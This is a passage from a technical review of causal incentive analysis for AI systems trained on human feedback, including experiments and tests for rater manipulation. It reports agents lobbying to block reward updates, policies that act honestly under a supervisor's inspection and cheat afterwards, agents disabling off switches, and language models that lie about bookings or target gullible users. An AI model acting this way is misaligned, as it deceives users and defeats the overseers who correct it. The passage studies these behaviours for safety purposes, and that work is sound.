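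Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that causal diagrams can't easily express relationships that change. Suppose a company sends answers that mention medicine to human raters and all other answers to an automatic grader. What the assistant writes then determines whether the score depends on a person. A diagram with both routes can still rule out ICIs correctly, but it doesn't show when each route applies. If some raters form a judgment and then choose a rating, while others choose a rating and then find reasons for it, a diagram can't include both arrows, because they would form a loop. Carey suggests that a probability tree, with a branch for each possible course of events, may describe such cases better.

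### Several decisions and several agents

The theorem covers diagrams with one decision, but an assistant makes many, and the incentive at one decision can depend on the others. Carey gives the example of a lock that opens only if two digits are both 9. If the agent has entered 9 first, the second digit matters and there is an ICI on it. If it has entered 8, the lock can't open whatever the second digit is, so there is no incentive. Similarly, an assistant's second reply might persuade only users whom the first reply has made receptive.

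An incentive at one decision may therefore exist under all optimal policies, under only some of them, or only when the agent chooses suboptimally at other decisions. Carey proves that the method described earlier for response incentives, which treats the other decisions as chance nodes, can rule out all three kinds of incentive at once.

The arrows into the other decisions are essential. Suppose an assistant's first reply changes a user's mood, the assistant adapts its second reply to that mood, and only the quality of the second reply determines the rating. The path runs from the first reply to the user's mood, then to the second reply, and then to the rating. An analyst who omits the arrow from the user's mood to the second reply will wrongly conclude that the assistant can't gain by changing the user's mood.

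Systems with several agents need more care. *Discovering Agents* returns to the actor-critic system, where the criterion fails to find an ICI on the state of the world. The theorem doesn't apply to the accurate, detailed diagram, which has two agents, the actor and the critic, with different utilities. A coarser diagram, with a single decision that leads to the state and then to the reward, gives the expected ICI. So although treating several decisions as one can cause errors, it can also correct them.

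### How much designers know

Everitt and colleagues accept that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, but argue that these often follow from how designers build the agent and its objective. This is a good defence for much of the training process. For example, engineers can confirm from the code that a frozen reward model receives only the text of an answer. They then know that there is no arrow from the current reader to the score, and can use missing arrows like this one to rule out an incentive.

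Designers know that an arrow runs from the system's answer to the person rating it, and they know where the rating goes once it is recorded. But they didn't design what happens between those two points, and they can't inspect it to confirm that a rater's mood has no effect on the rating or that a persuasive tone has no effect on trust. The cautious choice is to draw every arrow that might exist inside the person, but then the diagram can't rule out much about what happens there.

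Designs that cut the causal path outside the person are easier to check. A frozen reward model cuts it between the reader and the score, where engineers can inspect it. A path-specific objective (PSO) that protects one part of the human state depends on how that part connects to the rest of the person, which engineers have to find out by experiment.

Carey says the method is most useful when experts know which variables affect which others, but not by how much. They can't draw the graph if they know too little, and if they have abundant experimental data, they might measure the safety properties they care about directly instead.

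### Evidence that elicitation changes feedback

*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* shows that a designer could easily leave an arrow out of the diagram. Participants compared short paths taken by a vehicle in a simple game. Each move subtracted one point, collecting a coin added one, and reaching the goal added 50. The researchers first taught every participant these values, then varied how they asked for preferences.

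They tried to move people towards one of two standards. Partial return is the number of points earned along the path shown. Regret is how far the vehicle's moves fell short of the best ones available. A path that collects a coin but makes no progress towards the goal can do well on partial return and badly on regret.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Shift towards partial return | Shift towards regret |
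|---|---|---|---|
| Displayed the relevant figure beside each path | 39–43 | significant | significant |
| Trained people to use the standard | 10 | significant | significant |
| Trained people in one game, then tested them in another | 10 | significant | none |
| Reworded the question | 9 | significant | slight, not significant |

In the last experiment, the control group answered "Which path do you prefer?" and another group answered "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" The change in wording alone shifted people's choices towards partial return. In a version of the game with random events, the researchers hoped a different wording would shift choices towards a third standard, based on how much a path improved the expected outcome. It shifted them only slightly towards that standard, but significantly towards regret.

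The evidence for the wording effects is weaker than it may appear, because most groups were small and the statistical tests compared individual choices, with each person making dozens. The effects of displaying figures and training people are better supported. A diagram in which feedback depends only on the answers and on what people want would omit all these influences. The paper also cites earlier findings that annotators sometimes override their own judgment when they believe their responses will shape a learning system.

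The researchers controlled the question in these experiments, but a chatbot can affect how its users understand a request for feedback. Suppose the assistant in the running example ends its slanted answers with "Does that solve your immediate problem?", and this leads raters to judge the answer by a more generous standard. Without the closing question's effect, a PSO that protects only H (whether the rater has been swayed) gives a slanted answer 5.4 and a plain one 6.4. If the question adds more than one point to the slanted answer, the assistant will slant again. The question raises the score by changing what raters think they are rating. The diagram doesn't include this, so the objective counts the extra points as a direct effect of the answer.

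### Recovering the diagram by experiment

*Discovering Agents* describes how experiments could recover the diagram, including which nodes are decisions. It gives every ordinary node a mechanism node, which represents how that node depends on its parents. The mechanism node for a decision is the agent's policy. To test for an arrow from one variable to another, an experimenter changes the first, holds all the others fixed, and checks whether the second changes.

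Changing a mechanism differs from changing an ordinary variable because the agent can learn about the change and adapt its policy. In the paper's example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. It slips on ice and goes the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 percent of the time. If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left on most trials, the mouse learns to go left, so an arrow runs from the mechanism for finding cheese to the mouse's policy. If the ice makes the mouse slip more than half the time, the mouse learns to choose the direction away from the cheese's usual side, so its policy also responds to the mechanism for its position.

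A further test distinguishes the mouse's goal from its means of reaching it. The mouse stops adapting to the ice if its position no longer affects whether it finds cheese, so its position was only a means. The cheese is the goal because the mouse doesn't seek it as a means to anything else. The paper calls an arrow terminal if the policy still responds to changes in a variable's mechanism after the experimenter has cut off the variable's effects on everything downstream. Terminal arrows run from the mechanisms of utility nodes to those of decision nodes, so they identify both kinds of node.

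The same tests work on the running example with live ratings. If raters change so that the slanted answer sways only 10 percent of them, its rating falls to 5.4 and the retrained assistant answers plainly, so the policy responds to how easily raters are swayed. If every rating is the same regardless of the answer and the rater's state, the policy stops responding to this, so the assistant was swaying raters only as a means to higher ratings. The tests correctly identify the answer as the decision and the rating as the utility.

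If people change after the developers have collected their ratings for a frozen reward model, retraining on the stored scores gives the same policy. If they change beforehand, the reward model learns different scores and the assistant learns to answer plainly. For the redesigned recommender with a user model fitted to past clicks, *Discovering Agents* likewise draws an arrow from the mechanism for users' reactions to the mechanism for the score, and from there to the policy. The ordinary diagram is the same with or without this connection.

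The paper interprets such a connection as goal-directed influence on users and concludes that graphical incentive analysis is reliable only when no mechanism except a decision's has incoming arrows. This restriction is severe because the scoring function of any reward model fitted to human ratings depends on how people reacted. Drawing past raters and their ratings as ordinary nodes makes part of this dependence visible. Specifying which process the analysis covers also helps, because collecting ratings and training on them adapts to people's reactions, while training on stored scores doesn't.

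The paper defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A thermostat wouldn't adapt if someone replaced its heater with a cooler, but its designers would have built it differently had they known. By this definition, the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. Likewise, a training process is an agent, but a trained policy that no longer learns generally isn't.

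Under certain assumptions, the method provably recovers the correct diagram. One is that the agent responds optimally to every change, which imperfect training may not achieve. Another is that experimenters can make each variable depend on its parents in any way they choose. They can do this with simulated raters, but they can't choose how real people react to an answer. The method also assumes that different agents have separate utilities. When a person and an assistant share a utility, it attributes all their decisions to one agent.

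The types it assigns to nodes also depend on which variables the experimenter includes. If the experiments on the running example left out the rating, the tests would identify the rater's state as the utility, and the assistant would appear to sway people as an end in itself.

### Is the decision the network's internals or its behaviour?

Mechanism nodes also explain why Ward and colleagues treat a network's internals, rather than its behaviour, as the decision when an interpretability tool informs the rater. Their diagram has an arrow from the mechanism for human feedback to the mechanism for the internals, because training adapts the internals to the feedback. It has no arrow from the feedback mechanism to the mechanism for behaviour, because training leaves that mechanism unchanged.

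If the analyst leaves the network's internals out of the diagram, the behaviour becomes the decision, because training then changes how the behaviour depends on the user's question. This is acceptable when only the visible answer affects the rater. If an interpretability tool also reads the internals and its output affects the feedback, the diagram needs to include the internals to show that path. The result could also change if developers used feedback to adjust both the network's weights and a filter on its outputs, because the mechanism for behaviour would then respond to feedback too.

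### One diagram for a safe agent and an unsafe one

Even a diagram with the correct arrows may not distinguish a safe design from an unsafe one. Holtman (2020), in *AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function*, compares two agents that run a simulated car factory. Each starts with a reward function that gives twice as much reward for a petrol car as for an electric one. After each agent's sixth action, people use an input terminal to give it a new function that penalises petrol cars. An agent can delay this update by building nine petrol cars in a step instead of ten and using the remaining resources for lobbying.

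The baseline agent lobbied in every run where lobbying had any effect, and with enough power it prevented the update for all 25 steps. The safer agent never lobbied. Its reward has an extra term that compensates it for whatever it expects to lose when its reward function changes. Yet Holtman found that the same causal influence diagram describes both agents perfectly. The compensation changes how the reward depends on its inputs, but it doesn't remove any arrows from the diagram.

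This is consistent with the theorem, since a graph that admits an incentive allows both models that have the incentive and models that don't. Mechanism nodes can distinguish the two agents. Holtman proves that changing who or what controls the terminal does not change the safer agent's policy, provided the terminal's signals affect the rest of the world only through the agent's actions. The baseline agent's policy does respond to such changes.

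That property doesn't prevent all manipulation. In a second simulation, people who see the factory still making petrol cars after the update conclude that it is faulty and disable the petrol machinery. The safer agent plans as though its reward function will never change, so it expects to keep making petrol cars and eventually have its machinery disabled. At moderate levels of lobbying power, it lobbies to delay this, which also delays the real update.

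## Testing whether trained systems follow the incentive

A correct diagram describes only what an optimal policy would gain, and training seldom finds an optimal policy. The system may never try the behaviour that the incentive favours. Suppose the assistant in the running example starts out slanting one answer in a thousand, and its developers sample 200 answers per round of training. About 82 percent of rounds contain no slanted answer, so training has no slanting to reinforce in those rounds. Over ten rounds, though, there is an 86 percent chance that at least one appears. Training can also miss the benefit if its horizon is short. In the earlier two-turn example, an assistant credited only with its next rating had no reason to sway users early and collect generous ratings later.

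An assistant can also score well by learning that slanted answers earn about 7.8, without learning that they do so by swaying raters. While conditions stay the same, it behaves exactly like an assistant that has learned the whole causal path from answer to rater to score. Suppose the developers then tell both assistants that raters will receive a warning that stops them from being swayed. The assistant that learned the path would switch to plain answers, while the one that learned only the scores would keep slanting its answers until further training lowered the scores it expects from them.

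### Incentives that a learner may ignore

Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise performance. They call it revealed if a learner with enough capacity and experience would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, and pursued if the learner actually does so. A full causal model can show that an incentive is present, but whether a learner reveals or pursues it depends on the training algorithm.

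The design of the 2020 experiments is still useful. The tasks were so simple that a learner would almost certainly pursue any incentive that its algorithm revealed. In one task, a learner predicts two random numbers with mean zero and tries to minimise its squared error. Predicting zero for both is best for any single step. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero at the next step. The learner can therefore accept at least 0.25 of extra error now to make its next prediction easier.

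Learners trained with ordinary gradient descent did not take this opportunity, but population-based training, which copies the most successful learners, often produced learners that did, especially with large populations and frequent copying.

Even without copying, a learner set to ignore future rewards can act as if it valued them. In the other task mentioned earlier, an agent can give up half a point now to gain a full point at the next step. Krueger and colleagues ran Q-learning on this task with all weight on the immediate reward. In three of five runs, the agent kept making the sacrifice about 80 to 90 percent of the time. It usually repeated its previous action, so most of its experience was of sacrifices that followed sacrifices, which earned 0, and refusals that followed refusals, which earned −0.5. The two actions could therefore look about equally good, although refusing always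 earned half a point more immediately.

The effect also depended on capability. In the simulated recommender, population-based training caused more user drift than ordinary training only when the recommender's accuracy was above 60 percent, and it caused less drift below that level. Finding little drift with a weak model is therefore poor evidence that a stronger model trained in the same way would cause little drift.

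### Algorithms that overlook their supervisor

Learning algorithms also differ in which causal paths they take into account. *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Eric Langlois and Tom Everitt, 2021) demonstrates this with an agent that first chooses whether to do a task in simulation or for real. The agent earns 0 points in simulation and 2 for real if it does the task as intended. Exploiting a flaw in the reward function earns it one more point in either case. If the agent chooses the real task, a supervisor checks what its policy would do in simulation. If the policy would exploit the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the task and the agent loses 3 points.

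| Algorithm | Task chosen | Policy in simulation | Policy for real | Reward in the chosen task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | real | exploit | exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Virtual Sarsa | real | exploit | exploit, but the supervisor aborts | −3 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploit | exploit | 1 |
| Evolution strategies | real | honest | exploit | 3 |

Each algorithm settled on the same policy in all 100 training runs. Evolution strategies compare whole policies by the reward they produce, so they found the policy that behaves honestly under inspection and cheats afterwards. Q-learning values each step as if the agent will carry out the best next action itself, so its estimates don't account for the supervisor. Virtual Sarsa's estimates don't either, because they assume the agent will carry out the next action its policy would choose. Empirical Sarsa uses the next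 action actually taken, so its estimates account for interventions at later steps but not at the present one.

Ignoring the supervisor has a drawback. In two further environments, Q-learning and virtual Sarsa left an off switch alone but drank whisky that made their later actions erratic. The other two algorithms avoided the whisky but disabled the switch. Langlois and Everitt still consider the agents that ignored supervision arguably preferable in the main experiment, because their failures make the flaw in the reward obvious.

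This means two algorithms trained on identical human ratings can have different incentives to influence the rater. The experiments used tiny environments and no language models, so they don't show which of these patterns a chatbot would follow.

### Language models and susceptible users

Williams and Carroll tested this on language models in 2024. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model that its developer had already trained to behave safely. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, whose ratings came from another language model. The researchers then trained it to imitate the best-rated conversations and avoid the worst-rated ones. The model learned harmful behaviour in all four settings, and the behaviour raised ratings in a different way in each.

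| Setting | Behaviour learned | Why ratings rose |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style chat | Encouraging drug use, theft or violence | The user already wanted encouragement |
| Political questions | Agreeing with extreme opinions | The user already held them |
| Booking a ticket | Reporting a failed booking as successful | The user believed it |
| Advice about a risky action | Leaving out the drawbacks | The user took the action, enjoyed it and rated later replies more highly |

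Only in the last two settings does the path from the model's output to its ratings have to run through a change in the user. In therapy-style chat and political questions, the model could earn its ratings by matching what users already liked. Williams and Carroll therefore call the behaviour "feedback gaming" and reserve "tampering" for deeper and more lasting changes in people. The advice setting is the clearest case of influence that raises later ratings, but they concede it is unrealistic because they designed it so that users enjoy the harmful action.

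To test targeting, Williams and Carroll made only some therapy users "gameable", meaning that harmful encouragement could win their approval. The model still learned to single them out when they made up just 2 percent of users. It encouraged their harmful behaviour and treated the vast majority of other users appropriately. The effect showed little sign of fading at smaller percentages. Williams and Carroll also gave one trained model two user histories that differed only in character traits. The model responded harmfully to the gullible user and appropriately to the independent one.

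This comparison is close to an intervention on the trait V in the running example. It shows that the model's answer depends on the trait, but not that the model was trying to change anyone, since the two kinds of user also reward different replies.

Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training, even though exploration was limited to random sampling from a model whose initial behaviour was almost entirely unproblematic. The experiments provide less evidence about long horizons. Williams and Carroll tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable, and harm was not clearly greater than in conversations of one or two steps.

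Standard benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity missed much of the problem. Scores often barely changed, and when 2 percent of users were gameable, they matched the original model's. Devoting up to 75 percent of the training data to safety examples did little to reduce the harm. When a second model filtered out harmful conversations, the booking assistant stopped lying about its bookings but started talking users out of making them.

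### Evidence from real users

Company reports from 2025 and 2026 confirm that models exploit real users' reactions, though these reports can't separate the causal paths as a simulation can. When Han and colleagues trained a chatbot on heart emojis, the share of its replies containing "bye" rose from 0.72 percent to 2.0 percent with a small weight on hearts and to 2.8 percent with a larger one. Nie and colleagues stopped training their characters directly on predicted user reactions after one such experiment failed. Users tended to give a thumbs-up to the final answer rather than to a clarifying question, so the predictor favoured long answers over questions. They also tended to give one at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. In both products, the model could score well without changing users, by copying whatever accompanied good feedback.

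Experiments with people can measure whether a model influences them. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) studies conversations about public policy, finance and health with participants in the United States, the United Kingdom and India. It measures a model's propensity to use manipulative tactics separately from the tactics' efficacy in changing what people believe and do. A model changes the human state through manipulation only if it uses these tactics and they work. To connect either measure to an incentive, researchers would also have to show that the change in people raises the model's training score.

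### Guaranteeing the outcome

In their paper on intention, Ward and colleagues propose a test that requires no access to a system's internal picture of the world. Testers guarantee an outcome and see whether the system still behaves as before. If Γ stands for the way a system adapts its policy to its environment $\mathcal{M}$, and π is its normal policy, the system intends the outcome when

$$\Gamma(\mathcal{M}) \neq \Gamma(\mathcal{M}_{Y_{\pi|W}})$$

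On the right-hand side, the outcomes Y are fixed at the values π would produce in circumstances W. Both sets must be as small as possible, so that side effects don't count as intended.

Ward and colleagues prove that this behavioural test agrees with their definition based on the agent's own beliefs if the system responds optimally to every intervention and prefers one policy to another only for a strict gain. Trained systems meet these conditions approximately at best.

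Researchers have applied the test to an agent from earlier research that learned to play the video game CoinRun with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level. When the coin was put directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end anyway, so by this test it had never intended to get the coin. An agent trained with coins in varied places did change course. Neither high reward in training nor high ratings from people shows what a system has learned to aim for.

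Ward and colleagues also tried the test on GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 language model. When a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, GPT-4 told them to call for help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that the first reply was meant to get the user to seek help. In another conversation, GPT-4 was instructed to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user had said the word, but continued if the user said "apple" instead.

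A third example shows how the test can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, then refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make explosives. But the extra sentence may have shown GPT-4 what the text was about, or made it give more weight to avoiding harm. A prompt that guarantees one outcome can easily change something else. The examples were also single demonstrations, so they don't measure how often a model has a given intention.

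### What an adaptable agent must have learned

Behavioural tests are more informative if the system has learned how its environment works. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (Richens and Everitt, 2024) proves that any agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned this. Regret is the expected utility an agent loses compared with the best policy. If an agent's regret is at most δ after every change in a large set, an observer can use its policies to work out an approximate causal model of everything upstream of the utility. For small δ, the maximum possible error in each of the model's probabilities grows roughly in proportion to δ, and when δ is zero the model is exact.

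The proof finds the points at which the agent's decision changes. *Math for AI safety* (2026) introduces the idea with an agent that chooses between two treatments, and it also applies to the running example. Suppose experimenters prevent a share q of raters from being swayed by either answer, and tell the assistant q. The plain answer then gets an average rating of 6 + 0.4(1 − q), and the slanted one 5 + 2.8(1 − q). An optimal assistant gives the slanted answer until q reaches about 58 percent. An observer who knows how ratings depend on the answer and the rater's state can calculate from this switching point that slanting normally sways an additional 60 percent of all raters. An assistant whose model left out the rater would have no reason to switch there.

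The theorem applies only to an agent that can handle changes to every relevant variable in its environment and knows which change has occurred. The best policy must also depend on the environment, and the result can fail for rare, finely balanced environments. The original proof assumes that the agent's decision doesn't influence its utility through the environment. This excludes an assistant that earns ratings by changing the rater, so the switching-point example needs an extension of the theorem. *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (Ceriscioli and Mohan, 2025) proves the result for agents whose actions affect their environment.

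*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) drops a different assumption, that agents are told what has changed. The agents it studies must therefore hold in memory whatever they know about their surroundings. This is closer to the position of a chatbot that has to work out from a conversation how a user reacts.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers agents that pursue many goals in one fixed environment. Suppose such an agent achieves at least 96 percent of the best possible success rate on goals with up to 50 successive parts. Then, if a transition has a 70 percent chance of happening, the agent's policy must encode that chance to within about 9 percentage points. But no such inference is possible for an agent that is optimal only for goals it must reach with its next action. By analogy, an assistant trained only on its next rating might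 do well without any model of how people change.

An agent can also be skilled at many goals without knowing which of two simultaneous variables causes the other, but it needs to know this to adapt to changes in its environment. A versatile assistant may therefore have learned that swayed raters give high ratings without learning whether being swayed causes those ratings. The results of Richens and colleagues apply to environments that the agent can observe completely, and an assistant can't observe people completely. The results also show that a policy contains a model, but not that the agent uses it to plan.

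### Interventions that would reveal the path

Testers can check whether a trained model uses the path through the human by changing one link of that path at a time. In the running example, they could tell the assistant about each change below and compare its answers with those of an assistant that slants its answers out of habit.

| What changes | Assistant that uses the path | Assistant with a habit of slanting |
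|---|---|---|
| Both answers sway every rater | plain (10 against 9) | slanted |
| Neither answer can sway anyone | plain (6 against 5) | slanted |
| Being swayed no longer affects the rating | plain (6 against 5) | slanted |
| An irrelevant detail | slanted (7.8 against 6.4) | slanted |

The irrelevant detail serves the same purpose as "apple" in the GPT-4 test. If it also changes the answer, the model is probably reacting to the wording. Running the same prompts on a copy of the model saved before the feedback training would show whether that training produced the pattern.

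Testers need a different comparison to tell whether a model is merely matching what people already like. In the risky-advice setting of Williams and Carroll, they could compare a user who is still deciding with an otherwise identical user who has already taken the action. If the model leaves out the drawbacks only for the undecided user, it is probably trying to get that user to act. To test for targeting, testers could vary a user's susceptibility under two conditions, one where the rating is open to influence and one where an automatic grader controls it. If the model stops tailoring its answers to susceptibility under the automatic grader, the tailoring depends on the user's reaction.

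Reading a model's stated reasoning is a weaker check, because Williams and Carroll found that their trained models almost always justified harmful replies by appealing to the user's welfare. Editing the reasoning is more informative, but it works less reliably once the model strongly favors an action. In *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026), researchers injected a model's second-choice action into its reasoning. The model always switched its preference to that action when it had given its eventual choice a probability below 70 percent, but only 62.5 percent of the time when that probability was 95 percent or more. Testers who insert a statement such as "this user cannot be persuaded" should therefore do so early, before the model strongly favors an action.

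Researchers could also alter the model's internal representation of how the user will react. Finding such a representation isn't enough, because a model can hold information without acting on it. *They Infer What You Meant* (2026) describes a language model that encoded what a message's sender wanted but often didn't act on it. Strengthening one direction in the model's activations made it act on the sender's intent, but a simpler choice of direction at an earlier layer failed. If erasing the predicted reaction removed the slant from an answer and left the rest intact, that would be strong evidence that the model uses the prediction to influence raters.

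A model that passes a test on one task may fail on another. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) finds that rankings of models by how much they manipulate don't carry over between tasks. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) derives theoretical limits on how well anyone can predict an agent in a new environment from its past behaviour, even if a world model guides that behaviour. Testers therefore need to repeat these comparisons when the users, the task or the source of the ratings changes.
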